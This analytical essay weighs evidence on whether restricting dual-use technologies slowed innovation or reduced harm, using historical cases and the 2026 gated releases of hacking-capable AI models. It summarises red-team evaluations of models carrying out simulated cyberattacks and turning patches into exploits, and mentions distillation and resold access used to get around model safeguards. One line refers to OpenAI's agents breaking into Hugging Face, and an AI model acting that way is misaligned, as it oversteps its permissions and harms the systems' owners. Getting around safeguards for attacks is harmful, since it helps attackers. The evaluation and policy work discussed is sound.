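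Researchers also cannot observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons during the Cold War without the NPT, or how many more criminals would have escaped in the 1990s without encryption controls.

Both sides also tend to choose cases that support their position. Opponents of restriction cite encryption because the controls now look foolish, and supporters cite nuclear weapons because the worst has not happened. Neither side says much about less dramatic examples, such as the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which has largely held. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve some credit for mentioning a case that doesn't help their argument. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance.

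The record is also uneven, because historians can study restrictions that failed publicly and technologies that caused disasters, but restrictions that quietly prevented harm or blocked a useful invention leave little evidence. Statistical studies that compare many restricted and unrestricted research fields can partly correct for this.

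## What restrictions measurably did to innovation and safety

To measure what a restriction did, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. They usually find a similar group that was not restricted, or was restricted for less time, and compare how the two groups changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the groups share. Economists have learned a fair amount from it about research, where they can count thousands of patents, papers and genes. It can measure a restriction's effect on harm only when the harm is common, as illegal drug use is.

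### Research under security restrictions

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who received an order could not disclose the invention or obtain a patent until officials lifted the order. By the end of the Second World War the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

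Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to measure how secrecy affected companies and other patent holders. He compared established patent holders, which all had patents from before 1940 and at least one secrecy order, by the share of their wartime applications that officials ordered secret. His estimates imply that a firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in a field in 1946–50 if officials had sealed all of its applications in that field than if they had sealed almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was much larger for small firms, while firms with government research contracts showed no clear effect.

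Gross couldn't be sure whether the small firms had stopped inventing or just stopped patenting. He leaned towards the first explanation because large firms, which are usually more willing to rely on trade secrets, reacted less.

Gross also measured whether secrecy held back other inventors. He compared secret applications from 1940, which often stayed sealed for years, with those from 1945, which were free within months. Because officials had picked unusually important inventions for secrecy, he measured each group against ordinary patents of the same year and field and then compared the two results. With government contractors excluded, the 1945 group was nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents. The difference came mainly from patents that others filed three or four years after the original invention, and it then faded. Other inventors had apparently lost some years of follow-on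 work to secrecy, but the inventions were not forgotten.

The orders kept the inventions out of public view. Gross followed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Stems from secret patents suddenly became more common in books from 1945, and he saw no such jump for stems from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret. This is decent evidence that the policy did what Congress wanted, although other wartime secrecy ended at about the same time, and word counts don't measure what foreign spies had learned.

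No one knows how much the secrecy orders reduced American invention as a whole. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and a firm that left one field may have done equally useful work in another.

A secrecy order is an imperfect analogy for a gated release, because it stopped the inventor from selling the invention, whereas an AI company that withholds a model can still use it and sell access to selected customers. The result for contractors is probably the most relevant, because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted people and had the government as a customer. Organisations that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing are in a similar position, so an average across all users might understate the loss among outsiders.

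American rules on dangerous pathogens offer a more recent comparison. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 restricted who could work with "select agents" such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University counted the research papers published for each million dollars of US funding, and used a bacterium outside the rules, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a control. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) gives the results, from which the last column follows:

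| Pathogen | Under the new rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost per paper also rose 1.5-fold for the unrestricted bacterium used as a control, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by that rise leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These adjusted figures are still uncertain because the team could not match funding to particular papers. Funding for anthrax research also rose sharply after the letter attacks of 2001, and some of it paid for secure laboratories, which take years to produce any papers.

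The field grew under the rules, gaining papers and researchers after 2002. A few large institutions did not take it over, though some people had expected them to. But researchers entered and left the field faster than they did the control field. American scientists also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. If the rules caused that decline, they discouraged some of the safest work.

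That matters because much of this research is defensive. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such policies might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. The counts of published papers are consistent with higher costs for that work, but nobody can tell from them whether any vaccine was delayed. For AI, the episode suggests that generous funding can keep a restricted field growing even as each result costs more. Giving vetted defenders free use of a model may have a similar effect.

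### Restrictions that came from property rights

Some of the best measurements come from restrictions that had nothing to do with security. Between 2001 and 2003, the company Celera controlled data on about 1,700 human genes that it had sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research. Drug companies paid millions of dollars a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. It was widely known that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

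The public project had prioritized genes of known medical value, so Celera's genes were probably less promising to begin with. Comparing them with other genes from the same year may not isolate the effect of Celera's terms, so Williams (2010) made two further comparisons in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*.

| Comparison | What Williams found |
|---|---|
| Celera's genes and other genes sequenced in 2001 | 1.2 papers per gene by 2009 for Celera's, 2.1 for the others; diagnostic tests used 3% and 5.4% of them |
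| The same gene before and after it became free | About 0.11 fewer papers a year under Celera's terms, or roughly 45% of the average |
| Celera genes that became free in 2002 and those that became free in 2003 | Yearly papers evened out, but knowledge of the second group's links to diseases and other traits remained behind |

The last comparison is the most convincing, because earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it became free of Celera's terms. Williams could not rule out that an extra year under those terms had permanently set progress back by a full year. Overall, she estimated that the terms reduced follow-on research and products by 20% to 30%.

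None of the three comparisons can distinguish research that never happened from research that moved to another gene. Suppose two equal groups of genes would each have attracted 100 papers, but Celera's terms led researchers to move 10 of those papers from one group to the other. The restricted group would then have 18% fewer papers than the unrestricted group (90 versus 110), even though the total number of papers was unchanged. Williams also left open whether Celera did more good than harm overall, since competition from the company may have sped up the public project.

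A study of engineered mice measured the effect of easing restrictions. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on papers about those mice with research that built on papers about mice the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased significantly. Williams, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives a 20% to 40% rise in citations. The published version reported that new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of ideas, and that scientists created no fewer new mice than before.

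Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents, by contrast, had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment. One plausible reason is that a published patent discloses the gene's sequence, so scientists can read it and continue their work, whereas Celera put conditions on the data itself. If so, the harm from a restriction depends more on whether people can access something than on who owns it.

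Property rights and security restrictions exclude different people. Celera wanted customers, so companies could buy access. An official enforcing a secrecy order gained nothing by granting an exception, and applicants could not buy one. A gated AI release combines the two, because the developer excludes people on security grounds but earns money by admitting more of them. The figures for genes and mice are therefore a poor guide to the effects of an export ban, but a better guide to the effects of fees and paperwork for vetted access. Academics could use Celera's data for free and research still fell, so even mild conditions may deter people.

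The loss may not be the same size for AI. A biologist studying a particular gene has no substitute for it, whereas a researcher without the newest model can often do the work with a slightly weaker one. The loss is probably greater for someone studying the restricted model itself, for example to find out why it deceives its users.

### Lost sales and foreign substitutes

Export rules also raise the question of whether foreign customers will wait for permission or buy elsewhere. In 1999 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons because two American companies had helped China after failed rocket launches. Estimates vary with what they count, but they generally put American manufacturers' share of the world market above 60% in the late 1990s and at about half or less some years later. A European manufacturer advertised satellites without the American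 parts that would trigger the rules. In 2013 Congress allowed the controls to be loosened.

Industry groups blamed the export rules for the lost share. Others pointed out that European manufacturers were already improving and that demand had slumped when the telecoms boom ended. No comparable group of American satellites was outside the rules, so their effect is hard to test statistically. The market was also so small that a few contracts could look like a trend. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order is five percentage points of market share. The rules probably did some of the damage, but we can't tell how much from the fall in market share.

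Economists have better data on recent export controls against China. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under such controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion or so in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers the controls did not cover, much as American anthrax researchers coauthored less with foreigners even on safer work. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced this trade at home or in friendly countries. Their study covers controls on many technologies, so it doesn't isolate the effects of the chip rules that began in October 2022.

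Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the chipmaker's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, with Chinese suppliers taking the rest. He was arguing against US export controls, and Beijing had been promoting domestic chips long before the controls began. His figures also measure sales, not computing power. The controls may still have held back Chinese companies that replaced Nvidia chips with slower domestic ones.

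Lost sales matter for AI safety mainly because a developer can only monitor its own customers. If a foreign firm switches from a closed American model to a downloaded one, the American developer can no longer block any dangerous requests from that firm.

### Whether restrictions reduced harm

The benefits of restrictions are easier to measure for illegal drugs, because hospitals and police record the harm every day. Methamphetamine is a useful case because its key ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are dual-use chemicals also found in cold medicines. Making them requires a large industrial process, so there are relatively few suppliers, and a government can pressure them.

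*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied a US government operation in mid-1995 that cut the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The study found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and methamphetamine arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months.

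The changes were so large and sudden that they were probably not a coincidence. It is harder to know why the effect faded, because the evidence comes mostly from comparing the same market before and after the operation, and something else may have changed during those 18 months. Still, the operation reduced harm for more than a year, which is one of the clearest measured benefits of restricting a dual-use material.

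The laws on these ingredients, which Congress began passing before the 1995 operation, had less encouraging results. A 1988 federal law covered the ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed form. A 1993 law extended controls to ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law exempted medicines in blister packs. After each law, producers switched to whatever source remained unregulated, and many ended up buying ordinary cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by limiting how much cold medicine people could buy, and most required identification.

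Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare those that had already adopted limits with those that had not. The limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by about 36%. But they found no change in consumption, as measured by drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, and no rise in the drug's price after allowing for purity. Users had apparently switched to supplies from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were rising at the time. The laws still did some good, since these laboratories produce toxic waste, but they also made it harder for people with colds to buy medicine.

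The federal Drug Enforcement Administration reports much better results. According to its official history, seizures of small laboratories fell by 73% between 2003 and 2007, and methamphetamine use among employees halved between 2005 and 2007 (DEA, 2026). The agency credits its own enforcement, including joint work with Mexico. These figures compare the whole country at different times, so they also reflect everything else that changed over those years. The comparison between states removes such national changes, which makes it better evidence about the cold-medicine limits. But it would also miss a benefit that reached every state at once, and the economists' workplace data ended in April 2006. The agency may therefore be right that its wider campaign reduced drug use, but its figures can't establish this.

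*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* concludes that controls on the same ingredients did not necessarily reduce drug-related harm in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. It also concludes that organised crime and foreign suppliers became more involved. Small producers are easier to deter than organised groups, so a rule can reduce the number of offenders while leaving the more capable ones with a larger share of the market.

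Ordinary cybercrime is probably the closest AI equivalent, because it is also frequent and profitable, and criminals can switch tools. Restricting one American model is like limiting cold medicine in one state, in that it may reduce misuse of that model while criminals carry on with another. The 1995 operation is a better comparison for a model with no close rival, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even then, the supply differs because each batch of the drug uses up ingredients, so sustained government pressure can create another shortage. An open-weight model, once published, can serve any number of criminals.

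### Why costs are easier to measure than benefits

Harm from drugs is common enough to count, but the harms people fear most from advanced AI are rare or have never happened. A prevented disaster leaves little to measure, so the evidence on how much restrictions slowed innovation is stronger than the evidence on how much harm they prevented.

Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a restriction worked. Suppose that a technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a restriction would cut this to 1%. The chance of 20 years passing without a catastrophe is 0.98^20, or about 67%, without the restriction and 0.99^20, or about 82%, with it. Someone who initially thought the restriction was equally likely to work as described or do nothing should, after those 20 years, put the chance that it worked at only about 55%. The restriction could still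 be worth an enormous sum if it did halve the risk.

Research lost to restrictions is easier to measure than any attacks they prevented. Williams could compare hundreds of genes that became free in one year with hundreds that became free in the next, but nobody can compare a thousand worlds in which terrorists could easily get anthrax with a thousand in which they could not. A review that added up only the statistically significant findings would therefore be biased against restriction, because it would include the lost anthrax papers but omit any attack the rules had prevented.

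Supporters of restriction can't assume that its unseen benefits are large, since that would justify any restriction. Researchers can instead measure a step that leads to harm. For example, Gross checked whether secret inventions stayed out of books, and testers compare how much an attacker can do with and without a particular model. But success at one step may not reduce the final harm. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by more than a third while people kept using as much of the drug as before.

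Estimates of the harm to innovation also have gaps. Citations and papers are easy to count but only roughly measure the value of research, and losing 20% of minor papers would matter less than losing one vaccine. Restrictions may reduce safety in ways that haven't been measured, by slowing people who work on defences.

### When research and misuse need the same access

Opening access to genes and mice posed little obvious safety risk, so almost all the extra research that Murray and colleagues measured could count as a gain. The same increase in research on an AI model might come with more misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes much the same access whether the aim is to study them or to write code for an attack.

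Newcomers are the hardest group to account for when restricting access. In the mouse study, cheaper access helped partly because it brought in people who had not worked with those mice before and tried different ideas. An AI company that admits only established security teams will tend to exclude such people because they have no record to check. Admitting everyone would let them in, but it would also let in any attackers without a record.

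The measured losses from restricted genes and secret patents are most relevant to AI research that needs a model's weights or special tools from its developer, because excluded researchers can't get these elsewhere. Studying how a model represents a lie usually requires such access. The losses are much less relevant to blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests, which leaves most research on the model untouched. For example, if filters block hacking requests, a researcher can still use the developer's service to test whether the model gives bad medical advice.

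## How long restrictions last and whether defenders used the time

There is now enough evidence about the gated releases of 2026 to check how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model they could download, and whether defenders repaired much in the meantime. However, these releases had no control group like the one in the study of Celera's genes.

### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually measure the wait as a lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula. Suppose that an open-weight model released on date *D* scores *S* on some test, and that *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. Then

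lag = *D* − *T*.

In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index of ability, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could tell from that lag when an open-weight model would reach 60.

A hospital's security team in April would have wanted to know when attackers could download a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates available then showed only how long open-weight developers had taken to match older models. The essay *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes these forward-looking and backward-looking gaps, and also describes a bias in how the lag is measured. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run, so if testers try more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances at an early lucky pass and the lag looks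 longer than it is.

The formula also gives the lag only on the day a new open-weight model comes out. If these models come out every two months and are four months behind at release, the latest one people can download is four to six months behind.

### Estimates for hacking and for general ability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On 70 short tasks that test separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI put more trust in the short tasks because it had far more of them. It concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

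Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) has since given a similar estimate, based on a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Two other estimates cover general ability rather than hacking: *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
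|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

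Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in other tasks, though the estimates use different tests and models. The lag also depends on the attacker's hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A criminal who can't rent larger machines may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

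A long attack attempt cost AISI about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was much worse at long attacks, but an attacker with thousands of poorly defended targets may prefer a cheap model that often fails.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it said it would publish the weights within two weeks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model with AISI before then. One test gave the model 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and scored how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never got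 as far as running the attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

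These results show how much a lag can depend on small differences. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. If Kimi K3's average of 17 counts as roughly equal to 16, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the strict formula, the lag was just over three months, because Mythos Preview was the first closed model to average at least 17 steps. Neither figure measures how far Kimi K3 was from the best models of July.

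CAISI called the assessment preliminary, and its overall comparison of Kimi K3's hacking ability relied only on the Chrome test. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On December 8, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the model with Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models worked with the same tools, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no task and cost about $42 per successful run.

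AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The weights came out about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so seven months is a reasonable upper estimate of how long Mythos Preview stayed ahead of any model the public could download. That estimate fits Anthropic's June forecast that other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Closed models had advanced by then, as two from OpenAI had just broken into AISI's Zero Energy network.

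The window may have closed earlier, in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, thinks GLM-5.3 had already reached the level of Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's estimate does not support this, because a lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had between four and seven months, probably closer to seven.

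### Leaks before an open-weight model catches up

Attackers don't necessarily have to wait for an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within a month, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. That is only partly right, because GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, and attackers still had to get around them or obtain an approved account. Britain's NCSC reported illegally resold access in November, which suggests that some did.

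Thieves could also copy a model's weights, which would end its restriction at once. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, spreads the existing model's abilities more slowly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

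If companies do copy this way, safeguards may slow them down too. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was good at ordinary tasks but weak at attacks because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would collect few answers about hacking. This would explain why open-weight models lag further behind on hacking. The filters can't have been a lasting obstacle, though, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely caught up with Mythos 5 three months later.

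Open-weight developers can give defenders more time by delaying the release of their weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks is short compared with the time most repairs take, but the delay shows that even a company committed to publishing its weights may briefly restrict access first.

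### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it has searched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
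| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month during this period, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog. The real rate may be higher, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows of and many reports were recent.

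VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Some of this criticism relies on a misleading comparison. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's article against Anthropic's dashboard. The 629 patches include every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Most of the 37,966 findings had also never reached a maintainer, so maintainers had no chance to repair them. But the 629 may overstate Glasswing's effect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report, and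 somebody else may have prompted that patch.

The largest delay was in reviewing possible flaws before they could be repaired. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but that people had been able to review only about 6,000. Outside reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid. Cornelißen notes that this figure covers only about a sixth of the total, and that "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't want to fix.

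Anthropic's new service lets projects request free scans and receive the reports without Anthropic reviewing them first. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the review to maintainers, who were already short of time. Some had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, have published 34 reports from the service, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws. Since October 26 they have required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because they receive so many from all sources.

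Maintainers may be more likely to act on a report that comes with proof. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, in which people confirm every finding before reporting it. By his own count, maintainers have repaired 80% of its 120 findings, though these cover only 15 projects.

The public totals also omit many repairs that large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software, because they often don't announce how they found the flaws. These repairs may be Glasswing's main benefit. Mozilla has been unusually open about its work on Firefox. FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this partly to the model's ability and partly to its engineers having become much better at directing such models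 and filtering out false alarms.

Mozilla's experience is the best public evidence that early access can work. But Mozilla had experienced engineers, full control of its code and a way to deliver repairs to millions of people. A volunteer maintaining a small program has much less of all this. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repair the real bottleneck.

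### Secret flaws stay secret for less time

An unrepaired flaw that Anthropic has found is harmless only until attackers find it too. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 by November. In June it had already noticed that some of the patches in the ledger predated Anthropic's reports. In one case another security company, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

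Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the change takes effect in 2027 and that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A long secret delay therefore protects users less than it used to, but maintainers who could not meet a 90-day deadline will find 30 days much harder.

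Duplicates also weaken the case for restriction. If defenders find many of the same flaws with other tools, they needed Mythos Preview less, and it would have added less risk in an attacker's hands.

### From a published fix to a protected machine

Users remain vulnerable to a software flaw until the maintainer's fix reaches their machines. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, when attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw.

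*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. Including preparation, the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total. They spent about as much on Chrome without success.

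So the result does not mean that anyone with $1,000 could have done the same in September. Ament and colleagues also made no claim about the overall balance between offence and defence. But attackers are working on the same idea. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google found an AI tool designed to turn security patches into attacks.

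Every fix made during the head start that gated release gives defenders eventually becomes a clue to the flaw it repairs. The clue is of little use to attackers if users install the fix before attackers have a capable model. Anthropic considers Firefox close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads fixes automatically and needs only a restart. Firefox and Chrome now both issue updates every week. Hospitals install fixes much more slowly, so they will be exposed for longer.

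Ament and colleagues propose that developers keep a fix private until it is ready to ship and shorten the time between the fix and its release. These remedies have little to do with who may use a model. In September, the software developer jyn warned that Project Glasswing was running out of time because capable open-weight models had arrived, and thought the remaining hard part was deploying the fixes.

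### The attacks of autumn 2026

In mid-September, Sanabria's *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) still reported no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws. Attackers were using AI where it saved them effort, such as in writing deceptive messages. His best guess was that they had no need to look for new flaws because those known for years still worked so well.

One large campaign had already begun by then. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, describes a single operator who used several hundred AI agents to attack print-management software at the end of August. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The flaws it exploited had been public for only four days. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, so withholding the best American models could not have stopped the campaign.

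In October software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Two were in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. News of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and Amazon saw attempts to exploit them 12 hours before its release. Users could not have protected themselves from those early attempts by updating promptly.

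Each disclosure means that somebody has found a flaw, and often that a repair exists. A successful search by defenders would therefore produce a surge in disclosures, so a surge does not necessarily mean more harm. It does create a lot of urgent work, and organisations that fall behind have more publicly known flaws in their systems.

On November 24, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

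The rise began in September, two months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so open-weight models matching Mythos 5 can't have caused most of it. GLM-5.3, which came out in August, is a more plausible contributor, but so are better tools for running agents and criminals having had time to learn. The NCSC's remark about good practice is encouraging for organisations that can follow such practice. Many schools and small utilities can't, so attacks that are preventable in principle may still do a lot of damage.

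### Nathan Lambert's reconsideration of open models

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been available for over a month and little had happened. He also thought that people who warned of disaster had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

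In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and admitted he was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and expected an expensive change in how the industry builds and repairs software. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

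Lambert still thought some of the April warnings were exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert replied that an attacker needs more than a flaw. Someone with a working attack on Firefox, for instance, still has to get people to visit a website that uses it. He also saw reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

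Lambert's revised position is sensible, but it keeps a weakness of his original argument. GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent more than four months searching important software for flaws and fixing them. Mythos Preview's weights, if released, would have appeared in April, before most of that work. If little happened after GLM-5.3, that could be because such models are less dangerous than people feared, or because the delay gave defenders enough time to prepare.

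### Three readings of the same record

People who think the delay helped can cite Firefox, the partners' unpublished repairs and the absence of a catastrophe since open-weight models caught up. The last point is weak so far because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public only since November.

VulnCheck takes the view that the time was mostly wasted. Thousands of findings sat unreviewed while other people found the same flaws. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic used the head start, but it doesn't show that a shorter one would have been better, since slow defenders need more time. It does count against such a narrow release. If checking the findings was the bottleneck, admitting more qualified people in April might have sped it up, though it might also have produced even more reports for the same tired maintainers.

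A third view is that the restriction made little difference. The attackers seen in autumn mostly relied on familiar weaknesses and cheap models. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers can keep comparable abilities from malicious users elsewhere. Limits on American models also sometimes hindered defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

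VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Maintainers may have repaired the rest in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. Anthropic may also have spent its effort on unimportant flaws while attackers used others. Because the figure fits all three explanations, it can't by itself support VulnCheck's view that the danger was overstated.

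The delay probably also helped some defenders more than others. It could have protected Firefox users, done little for a small project with a hundred unread reports, and made no difference to a school with an exposed print server.

### The missing comparison

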